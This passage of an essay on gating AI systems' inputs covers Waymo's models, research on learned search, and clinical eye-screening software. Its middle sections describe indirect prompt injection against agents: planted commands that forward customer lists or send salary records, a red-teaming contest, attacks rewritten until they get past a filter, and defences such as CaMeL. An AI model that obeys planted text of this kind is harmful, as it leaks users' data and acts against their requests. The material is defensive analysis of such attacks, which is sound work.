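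The Waymo Foundation Model has two main parts that take in the surroundings. One supports fast reactions and combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The other is a vision-language model, which relates images to text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, because it wanted Gemini's broad knowledge for rare events, and then fine-tuned it on driving. For instance, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

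The simulated environments are broader still. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes as the car's cameras and lidar would record them. It is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on an extremely large and varied set of videos. Waymo built on Genie 3 because a simulator trained only on Waymo's own road data would learn from limited experience. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a tropical street covered in snow. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage, including some from Norway, into a simulation.

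The company's gates are meant to exclude some of these scenes. Waymo suspends service in severe weather, yet it simulates floods and tornadoes. That is sensible, because a gate can miss a flooded street and the car then has to handle it. But it also means that the conditions the gates accept in service are a poor guide to the range of situations the developers prepared for.

Waymo distils large "teacher" models into smaller "students" that can run in the car, which fits Drexler's point that limited computing power forces choices about what to keep. But the distillation is meant to retain the teachers' understanding, and the onboard design mirrors the large model. The driving model also learns by trial and error in simulation. Waymo's posts do not give the share of its training that comes from general text, video or generated scenes, and they report no test for learned search.

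Waymo has also been moving away from narrow components. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. This was close to Drexler's picture of bounded services, but within a single vehicle. Waymo found that such a system became unmaintainable at scale and now prefers fewer, larger models, so operating within a geofence did not lead it to train narrowly. These posts are promotional, which makes them weak evidence of how well the system works, but they are good evidence of what the company chose to build.

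The geofence doesn't remove people from the environment either. The foundation model predicts what other road users will do, a task that Hubinger and colleagues thought might encourage learned search.

Language models behind narrow interfaces show the same separation more clearly. Michaud and colleagues observe that today's specialised models are typically general ones with some further training. A clinic might use one to sort patients' messages into six categories, but the model would still have whatever it had learned about cooking or programming. The categories limit what the model can return, but free-text messages can still draw on abilities unrelated to sorting. This is one reason designers of AI agents also restrict what the model reads.

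### What experiments show about diversity and search

Several experiments support the first part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, that varied training favours general methods over stored answers. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on mixtures of simple tasks. In one, a model saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next. A model trained on a few urns treated each new urn as one it had seen before, while a model trained on many estimated the new urn's contents from the draws. The same shift appeared in two other kinds of task. With an intermediate number of tasks, models that first learned the general method could switch to memorising if training continued.

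A theoretical study of a similar setting, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), finds that the amount of data needed to learn the general method does not depend on how many topics the training covers. Hubinger and colleagues had to assume something close to this when they held the resources required for search, f(x), constant as N grew. For agents that learn by trial and error, *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that more varied early training nearly eliminated the performance gap on later tasks.

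A general method need not involve search, though. Estimating an urn's contents, for example, is closer to counting. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) tested search directly by training transformers to find paths through networks of linked points. Randomly generated examples rarely required looking many steps ahead, and models trained on them did not learn to do so reliably. A model trained on an even mix of short and long problems searched almost perfectly. When its training problems required looking at most 12 steps ahead, it could also solve problems that required 13 or 14, but no more. This supports the argument, though the variety that helped was in the difficulty of the problems, which all had the same subject.

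Narrowing the training data can also lead a model to learn a more general method. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a transformer can tell if any path connects two points. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can follow paths of up to 3^L steps, or nine steps for two layers. When too many training examples contained longer paths, training favoured the shortcut of guessing that two points were connected if each had many links. Standard two-layer models trained on random graphs were almost perfect on similar graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains. Removing the examples that were too hard for the model led it to learn an exact, general algorithm instead. The model only checked whether a path exists and did not choose the best action, so it was not a learned optimiser,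 but the result shows that narrower data does not always lead to simpler methods.

The clearest example of search arising from a narrow task comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent trained only on this game, always with four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with. The researchers could read from the agent's internal activity which way it was going to push each box. They saw it drop routes that would not work and form longer ones. When they altered these plans, its moves changed to match. The process resembled a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which reverse-engineered a network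 of the same type, cautions that other architectures and games may lead to different algorithms, and that some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained.

Sokoban is a narrow domain, but almost every puzzle needs its own solution, so N in the formula is large. The same is plausibly true of a robotaxi in one city, because traffic keeps changing on the same streets. Restricting a system to one game or one city therefore may not remove the kind of variety that favours search.

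Mathematical results give a further reason for doubt, because they suggest that a system may still learn how its world works when its range of goals is somewhat reduced. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. A planner could use such a model to compare actions, though the model is not itself a search. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random or cannot see everything, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model of their surroundings.

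Experiments on small networks support the link between varied training and general methods, and the Sokoban results show that a network can learn to search. The claim that restricting a large commercial system's tasks would prevent learned search still rests on argument, since none of these experiments compared a confined product with an unconfined one.

### What a gate still does for a general model

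Drexler's translation example suggests a reply to these doubts. Users of a translation system care whether it translates properly, and what else it knows may not matter if nothing they can enter makes it do anything else. A gate can provide this kind of assurance without changing the model. If a form is simple enough, like the earlier one with a date field and a menu, developers can test every possible input and see every output in advance, whether or not the model searches internally.

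When a gate accepts a larger set of inputs, it can still keep the inputs in use close to those in testing, as the error bound requires. This helps even if the model has learned the wrong goal. An agent that has learned to head for red things rather than doors will keep reaching doors as long as the gate admits only buildings with red doors. But the mistake stays hidden, and it may be worse when it appears. In an unfamiliar building, a model with fixed responses might stall, while one that searches could competently pursue the wrong object, yet each would count as one failure in the error bound.

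Operators can also restrict a system's memory and computing time. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to be easier for systems that can store and recall information, and Drexler notes that software can separate performing a task from learning over time. Clearing a system's memory between tasks prevents it from carrying plans from one to the next. Limiting its computing time may also help, since the Sokoban agent performed better with extra time to compute. This limit would reduce how much search a trained model can do, but also its performance on the intended task.

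Waymo also checks the model's output. A separate system in the car compares each planned path with physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that risks a collision. This works whether the planning model is narrow or general, but the checker also uses AI and needs its own testing.

Developers can't test every input a system might receive from a city street or an inbox, so they have to rely on samples. Testing an agent only in mazes with red doors can't show whether it heads for doors or for red things, however many mazes are used. To find out, developers have to include a door of another color, such as blue, even if the input restrictions are supposed to keep blue doors out.

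## Controlled experiments: AI agents with restricted interfaces

Testers can choose the mazes for an experiment, but an AI agent that handles email or browses the web reads whatever other people have written, and some of them write to mislead it. Several research groups have tested whether a restricted interface protects agents from such people, and have counted the tasks that the restriction stops agents from doing.

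### Commands mixed with data

Current agents generally combine the developer's instructions and the task material into one input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes prompt injection to this design, which may lead the model to obey a command in an email or file as if it came from the user. When the attacker is a third party, researchers call the attack *indirect* prompt injection or agent hijacking.

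An attacker can plant text where an agent will read it, without having access to the agent itself. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists malicious sites, third-party frames inside other pages, and user reviews as places where such text can appear. The harm depends on what the agent can do. A chatbot that only answers questions may give a wrong answer, but an agent with access to a bank account can send money.

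Developers train models to ignore planted commands, which helps but doesn't guarantee that they will. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Some models resisted much better than others, but more capable models were not always harder to fool. Because an attacker needs only one input that works, many designers now assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what can happen when it is.

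### Six ways to separate reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees, each of which prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

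The strictest design is the *action selector*. The model receives the user's request, picks an action from a fixed list, and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings. Text planted in an order or a web page cannot reach the model. But the model also can't summarise a page or choose a second step based on the result of the first.

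In *plan-then-execute*, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads outside material. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text in a calendar entry can change the contents of the email, but it cannot add a third step. The agent therefore cannot do tasks whose steps depend on what it reads, such as following the instructions in a landlord's letter.

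In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a constrained answer, such as yes or no. To collect this month's invoices, each copy decides whether its file is an invoice, and the agent then sends the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause its own inclusion but cannot affect how the system treats the other files. The copies cannot compare documents or report anything the answer format doesn't allow.

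The *dual LLM* pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two language models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted material, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into labelled containers, and the privileged model can order "send container 1 to the address in container 2" without seeing inside either. Ordinary software fills in the contents when it carries out the order. The contents of a container therefore can't lead the privileged model to reconsider the task.

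In *code-then-execute*, the privileged model writes a whole program before any model reads the untrusted material. Unlike a fixed list of steps, a program can repeat steps and choose between them, but it still fails in situations it was not written to handle.

The last pattern, *context minimisation*, is meant to guard against hostile or careless users. The system turns a customer's request into a database query and deletes the request before the model writes a reply. A customer asking for a car quote then can't talk the chatbot into a large discount. The model also can't respond to anything in the request that the query left out.

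### An email assistant with typed fields

A hypothetical heating repair firm receives 200 emails a day. A quarantined model reads each one and fills in three fields: the type of request, a date, and whether the heating has failed completely. The type comes from a menu of six: book a visit, move a visit, cancel a visit, send an invoice copy, complain, or other. The date must fall within the next 365 days or stay blank. These fields allow 6 × 366 × 2 = 4,392 combinations, and ordinary software rejects anything else.

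The software then looks up the sender's address in the customer records and takes the action listed for that form in a fixed table. It might offer available appointments near the date, or send an invoice copy to the address on file. Every reply is a template. Complaints, messages from unknown senders and anything marked "other" go to staff.

Suppose an email contains a planted command to forward the customer list. Even if the reading model follows the command, it can only produce one of the 4,392 forms, and none of them forwards the list. The developers can follow the advice of language-theoretic security and check in advance what each form leads to, although they could never check every email.

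A valid form can still contain false information. Someone impersonating a customer could cancel that customer's January visit, so the firm also needs to authenticate senders or send a confirmation message to the address on file. The reading model can also make mistakes, such as missing the "not" in "do not cancel". The form's fields limit the damage from these mistakes but don't make them less frequent.

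Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar form for a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms before passing them on. They conclude that the form keeps injected instructions out of the summary and preserves most of the chatbot's usefulness, provided that symptoms fit a rigid format. At the repair firm, suppose that 150 of the 200 emails fit the form completely and 30 go to staff. The other 20 get an ordinary category but include something that the form drops, such as a new gate code. The firm's log would show 170 emails handled automatically, or 85 percent, although the form fully captured only 150, or 75 percent. The firm would learn about the missing details when they caused problems, such as an engineer arriving without the gate code.

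Some of the most useful requests don't fit into fields. In one sample request from *Design Patterns*, the user asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, based on the user's recent mail. The assistant would have to read a stranger's free text, search private messages and write free text back. Plan-then-execute and the dual LLM pattern can set the order of these steps in advance, but a hijacked model could still put private information in the reply. The user could approve each reply before it is sent. This is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice interface, and even a careful user can miss information that an attacker has hidden in the reply.

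### CaMeL and what it costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judged usefulness by argument, without measurements. CaMeL, a working version of code-then-execute that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has been tested several times. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program before seeing any outside data, and an interpreter, which is conventional software, runs it. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, a quarantined model extracts it.

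The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and checks it against a set of rules before every action. In the schedule example, a rule might allow calendar text in the body of the email but block any recipient address that came from an incoming message. The fixed program keeps planted text from adding actions, and the rules limit how that text can influence the permitted ones.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks from ETH Zurich covering office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Each security test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with planted text that tries to make the agent do something else. Testers record whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), almost no attacks on CaMeL succeeded in AgentDojo, and task completion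 remained high.

Other teams have since found similar security at a higher price. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran CaMeL on three of the four settings. The table gives their results for three models as numbers of tasks completed when no attack was present, first without CaMeL and then with it.

| Model | Banking (16 tasks) | Slack (21 tasks) | Travel (20 tasks) | All 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
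| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 → 7 | 20 → 5 | 11 → 11 | 70% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 → 6 | 17 → 5 | 12 → 5 | 63% → 28% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 15 → 6 | 20 → 4 | 16 → 12 | 89% → 39% |

*AgentSys* (2026) reports a drop of the same size for GPT-4o-mini, which completed 63.5 percent of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and less than half as many with CaMeL.

The losses are heaviest in Slack, probably because many of those tasks send the agent from a message to a website and back. In one, the agent has to invite a colleague whose email address is on her own website. Most travel tasks involve looking up hotels and restaurants. Claude lost none of these, but Gemini lost more than half, so the losses seem to depend partly on how well a model can write a program in advance. One task is worth about five or six percentage points in each setting, so small differences mean little, but the drop in Slack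 is far too large to be chance.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, and no attack succeeded in banking or Slack tasks with any of them. Without a defence, AgentDojo's standard attack worked in 87 percent of Slack cases with Gemini. In travel tasks, up to 5 percent of attacks succeeded against CaMeL. A fixed program controls what the agent does but not whether its answer is true, so a planted hotel review can still influence which hotel it recommends.

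### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo suits systems that plan ahead. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. To test the opposite case, they built AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks all require replanning. The tasks cover shopping, daily life and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo.

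With no defence, GPT-4o completed 53 percent of the AgentDyn tasks, and 38 percent of attacks succeeded. CaMeL blocked every attack on GPT-4o, but it also kept GPT-4o and the other models from completing any tasks. With DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve changes to it, GPT-4o completed 30 percent of the tasks, and 0.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

CaMeL's score of zero was almost inevitable, since all 60 tasks are of the kind it excludes. Li and colleagues also instructed the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which a real assistant could do when it got stuck. Replanning is necessary in 6 percent of the tasks in one benchmark and all of them in the other, but neither figure measures how many real requests need it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data, while Ma and colleagues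 expect users to delegate details rather than spell out every step. How much CaMeL limits an agent in practice depends largely on which group is right.

ROPE, a newer design by Ma and others, lets the agent change its plan but accepts a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if the value traces back to the user. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it completed 43 percent of tasks, compared with 47 percent for the undefended agent, and reduced the standard attack's success rate from 51 to 2 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 37 to 25 percent. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 11 to 15 percent of attacks still succeeded with GPT-4o-mini. ROPE's developers helped run these tests, so a replication would be useful. But the results suggest that much of CaMeL's loss in task completion comes from freezing the plan, and that tracking the source of each value reduces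 completion less.

All these designs work best when each action has a clear meaning. "Send email" does, but a click might log in, delete a file or buy something, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write down in advance what to do in situations such as a cookie notice appearing or the browser already being open. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL in AgentDojo.

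Foerster and colleagues report that the restricted agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the restricted agent solved 28 percent of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unrestricted. A user who can't tell which attempt worked should expect a success rate closer to the lower figure. Planted text could not add steps to the plan, but a misleading screen could still make the agent follow the wrong prepared branch. Foerster and colleagues tried two kinds of cross-check against this, but attacks got past both.

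In *INFUSE* (2026), a simplified control modelled on CaMeL did not clearly reduce successful attacks on agents that run typed commands. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, cut task completion by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured. The study restricts its conclusions to its own adaptations and did not rebuild the full CaMeL system. Its results are therefore weak evidence against CaMeL, but they are a good reason not to expect the same protection from a partial copy.

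### What a fixed set of attacks misses

AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks, and a defence can learn to recognise them without being secure. A filter called PIGuard blocked all of them when Ma and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini. They then had another model rewrite the planted text over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked, and 28 percent of the resulting attacks succeeded. In CAISI's experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since replaced, attacks tailored to the model raised the success rate from 11 to 81 percent. Allowing 25 attempts instead of one also raised CAISI's average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57 to 80 percent.

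A low score may also be due to the model rather than the defence. Without a defence, the standard attack fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 percent of cases, so every defence tested with that model looks excellent. Li and colleagues focused on somewhat older models because newer ones had probably seen the standard attacks in training.

Attacks also got through more often when the user's request was open-ended. After the rewriting, attacks got past PIGuard in 54 percent of cases where the user let the text decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. When the request specified everything, 17 percent got past. In the first kind of task, the planted text can look like one more item on the list, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands has little to find. Users can therefore reduce the risk themselves by making specific requests.

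Rewritten attacks still give only a minimum estimate of the danger, because a real attacker can keep going after six rounds. Developers can evaluate CaMeL, or the repair firm's form, without such tests by inspecting the rules to see which actions planted text can influence. Attack tests then help them catch mistakes in the rules or the software.

### Limiting what can leave

OpenAI sells, or rather includes with its accounts, a restriction that works at the other end. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented the optional setting in February for businesses, schools and other organisations with managed accounts. In June the company began extending it to personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, the setting has these effects:

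- Web browsing uses only cached pages, which are stored copies and may be out of date.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, is off.
- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, is off.
- Code written in Canvas, a shared editing window, cannot connect to the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.
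- On personal accounts, connected apps lose live access and the ability to make changes where these conflict with the setting's protections.

In managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay available. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users can turn it off for a single chat.

Nearly everything on the list closes a route by which information could leave. Even a request for a web page can carry data to whoever runs the site, so browsing uses cached pages and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. According to the help page, planted text can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong, and the setting cannot guarantee that no data will escape.

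Unlike a limit on inputs, a limit on outputs restricts what can happen after the model reads something, rather than what it reads. Suppose a contract uploaded to ChatGPT contains planted instructions to misstate a deadline and send the user's salary records to a stranger. Lockdown Mode is designed to stop the records from being sent even if the model obeys, but it doesn't stop the model from misstating the deadline. Because Lockdown Mode barely changes the distribution of inputs, it also doesn't stop the model from misreading an honest contract with an unusual layout.

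The repair firm's form limits both the reading model's output and the software's input, since the software receives only the form. This makes the software entirely predictable, but the reading model must still handle any email that someone sends. Most of the six design patterns have this structure, so they make the agent's actions more predictable than the text it reads.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, explains why a company might restrict outputs first. Data theft requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send the data out, and removing any one of the three prevents it. An assistant without private data or outside content is not much use, so removing the way out usually reduces its usefulness least. Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because its limits are fixed rules and do not rely on another AI model that an attacker might fool. But Willison also points out that the mode's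 existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI has not said how many attacks the mode stops or how much work it prevents users from doing, so its performance can't be compared with the AgentDojo results.

### Lists of approved sites

An allowlist of websites is a more direct way to restrict a browser agent's input. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators allow or block specific sites for Claude in Chrome, and recommends that organisations with sensitive data allow only approved tools. For organisations that handle medical records under the US privacy law HIPAA, the browser agent is off by default. If an owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner approves specific sites or changes the default policy. Programmers who give Codex internet access can set a similar allowlist and also limit the kinds of web request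 it may make.

In Google's design for Chrome, each task has its own list of sites the agent may use. Parker describes two sets of sites, those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. An agent collecting ingredients for a recipe might read a cooking site and add items to a basket on a grocer's site. Chrome would not show the agent a frame from any other site, even if the frame were embedded in a page the agent may read. A separate checker that never sees web content decides which sites are relevant. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

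An administrator's list is predictable, but it blocks every useful site that nobody thought to add. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a coding agent limited to trusted documentation to be significantly less useful. A list drawn up for each task should block less, but it relies on a model to judge what is relevant, and the model can be wrong. Parker expects to keep adjusting Chrome's checks to reduce unnecessary friction, but gives no figures for how often the checks block something the user wanted.

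Both kinds of list approve whole sites, and many sites publish text from strangers. AgentDyn places its web-page attacks in advertising banners because anyone can buy one. Hiding frames from unapproved sites would remove many of these banners but not a planted product review, because the shop itself serves the review as part of the page the agent came to read.

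## Clinical trials and field studies: eye screening with fixed cameras and image checks

Patients want a correct result from eye screening, so they don't try to fool the software. The inputs that cause trouble come from cataracts, small pupils and hurried photography, which means eye screening tests input gates only against accidents. An eye doctor can also examine the patients whose photographs the software refused and find out whether they were ill, a check that robotaxi records don't allow.

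In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, before patients notice anything wrong. But fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Software that reads retinal photographs could let family practices do the screening.

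### How IDx-DR controls its photographs

The IDx-DR program checks for more than mild retinopathy and gives its result without a doctor reading the photographs. The operator uses one model of camera, the Topcon NW400, to take two pictures of each eye, one showing the area around the optic nerve and the other the centre of vision.

A first algorithm checks whether the pictures cover the right area and have good enough focus, colour and exposure. The check takes seconds, so the operator can try again while the patient is still there. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. Only pictures that pass go on to a second algorithm, which searches for signs such as small haemorrhages and combines them into one result. If no set passes, the patient gets no result.

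This procedure keeps the input very stable for any one eye. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary, describes a test in which 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, with three operators and two cameras. Five of the 240 sets of pictures failed the quality check, all from the same person. Of the remaining 235 sets, only one gave a different result from the others from the same person. But eyes still differ from person to person, and most of the difficulties in later studies come from the patients or the conditions in the clinic.

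### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system in 2017 on 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care offices. None had an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial excluded anyone with persistent blurred vision or a history of retinal surgery. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes with a different camera, and experts at a reading centre graded these pictures without knowing the software's results.

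The software and the experts both produced a result for 819 participants. Of the 198 with more than mild disease, IDx-DR flagged 173. After a statistical adjustment, its *sensitivity*, the share of ill people whom a test flags, was 87.2 percent. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy people whom a test clears, was 90.7 percent, counting people with mild retinopathy as healthy. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85 and 82.5 percent. IDx, the company behind the software, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

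IDx-DR gave a result to 819 of the 852 participants whom the experts could grade, or 96.1 percent. This coverage figure includes wrong answers. About 65 percent of participants needed only one set of pictures, while almost a quarter needed three or more retries and the drops. Without the drops, roughly a quarter of participants would have left without a result.

Sensitivity and specificity exclude the 33 people whom the software refused, ten of whom had the disease. If those ten count as missed, IDx-DR found 173 of the 208 participants with the disease, or 83 percent. If every refused patient sees an eye doctor, the whole procedure finds 183, or 88 percent. The value of the image check therefore depends partly on what happens after a refusal, which the trial did not test.

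The trial only partly shows who goes without a result. Seventy-three participants completed every step but lacked either an expert grading or a result from IDx-DR. Of these, 48 percent had a clouded lens or one that the experts could not grade, compared with 10 percent of the others, and 47 percent were Black, compared with 28 percent of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, though the difference between these two proportions is significant in a simple test. More than half of the 73 lacked the expert grading, so the figures do not describe only the people for whom the software gave no result.

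An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less skilled photography in the clinics and a less selected group of patients. They also point out that the experts' pictures in the trial covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's. Some of the missed disease may therefore have been outside the software's pictures, where a quality check could not have helped.

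### Conditions of use in the clearance

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had cleared to make a diagnosis on its own. The clearance resembles a driving system's operational design domain in that it limits use to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to one camera, the Topcon NW400. The label includes an instruction not to submit pictures that are poor quality, scanned or of anything other than a retina.

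The label also requires users to retest the patient immediately or refer the patient to an eye doctor when the software refuses a photograph. It warns that if the software still gives no result after the drops, the patient may have a cataract or retinopathy that threatens sight.

The FDA turned many of these conditions into a general rule for retinal screening software. The rule, published in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), requires makers to supply a training programme, specify the minimum camera hardware, and test how much results vary with the operator and the camera. Makers must test the software "under anticipated conditions of use". Labels must describe the patients and clinics in the trial and warn about anything during imaging that affects image quality.

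These conditions restrict the equipment and the kind of patient more tightly than they restrict a clinic's daily routine. The rule sets no limit on how many patients an operator photographs in an hour, and no minimum share of patients who must get a result. The maker's usability plan for IDx-DR aimed for acceptable pictures from at least 80 percent of people, so a product could meet that goal and still give no result to one patient in five.

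The narrow task also means that IDx-DR, which looks only for diabetic eye disease, can miss other eye diseases in people with diabetes. Eleven participants in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of those six would have glaucoma. The FDA responded with a warning on the label that patients still need separate glaucoma checks.

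### The Thai clinics

Google tested its screening software in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could in principle answer in under ten minutes. Researchers watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), which describes a tension between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could supply.

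The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a set quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing rejected pictures. Slow internet connections also delayed the images it accepted, because the software ran on distant servers. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

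Patients whose pictures failed the image check had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated because they believed some of the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes.

A specialist would have read these same pictures under the old arrangement. When the software refused them, patients had to travel instead, which left some worse off than if the clinic had never installed it. But in an American family practice that had no camera before, a refused patient would in most cases have needed an appointment with an eye doctor anyway.

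Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the refused pictures alongside patients' medical records, instead of the system automatically referring every such patient. The change reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The study relied on observation and interviews, which are better suited to explaining refusals than counting them, and Beede gives no figures for the journeys saved.

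A larger study of the same screening programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4 percent, against 84.8 percent for the regional specialists who checked each image. Specificity was about 95 percent for both. The software was therefore at least as accurate as the available specialists, and the problems in the clinics came from the conditions in which it was used.

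The Thai programme referred 2,412 of these patients, or 31.5 percent, but that number combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and unusable images. The study also excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed. A 2026 review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, gives a rejection rate of 8 to 39 percent for images in Thailand, which suggests that conditions varied widely. Google reports that the software has now supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

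### What researchers have measured since 2025

The most informative recent study is *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025), which tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German hospital specialising in diabetes and heart disease. In 98 percent of cases, the camera was the same model as in the American trial. The main difference from that trial was that staff used no eye drops. An ophthalmologist later examined every patient's eyes with the pupils dilated, including patients whose images the software had rejected.

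IDx-DR rejected the pictures of 438 patients (25.5 percent), and staff could not get all four pictures for another 133. The remaining 1,145 patients (66.7 percent) received a result. Without pupil-dilating drops, the American trial would have produced results for about 75 percent of its patients, so the lack of drops at the German hospital appears to explain most of the gap between the two. The German patients were also more varied, with ages from 6 to 97.

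IDx-DR did as well on the pictures it accepted as it had in the trial, with a sensitivity of 90 percent. Sensitivity falls to 53 percent if every patient without a result counts as missed, which is what the hospital would get if nobody followed up the patients whose pictures IDx-DR refused.

Patients with more than mild disease were more likely to get no result. The published rates imply that this happened to 130 of 313 such patients (42 percent), compared with 441 of the other 1,403 (31 percent). This difference is too large to be chance. Age may explain part of it, since patients with moderate disease averaged 58 years old and those with none averaged 47, and cataracts and small pupils become more common with age. A gate that checks only picture quality can therefore turn away the people screening is meant to find more often than it turns away others.

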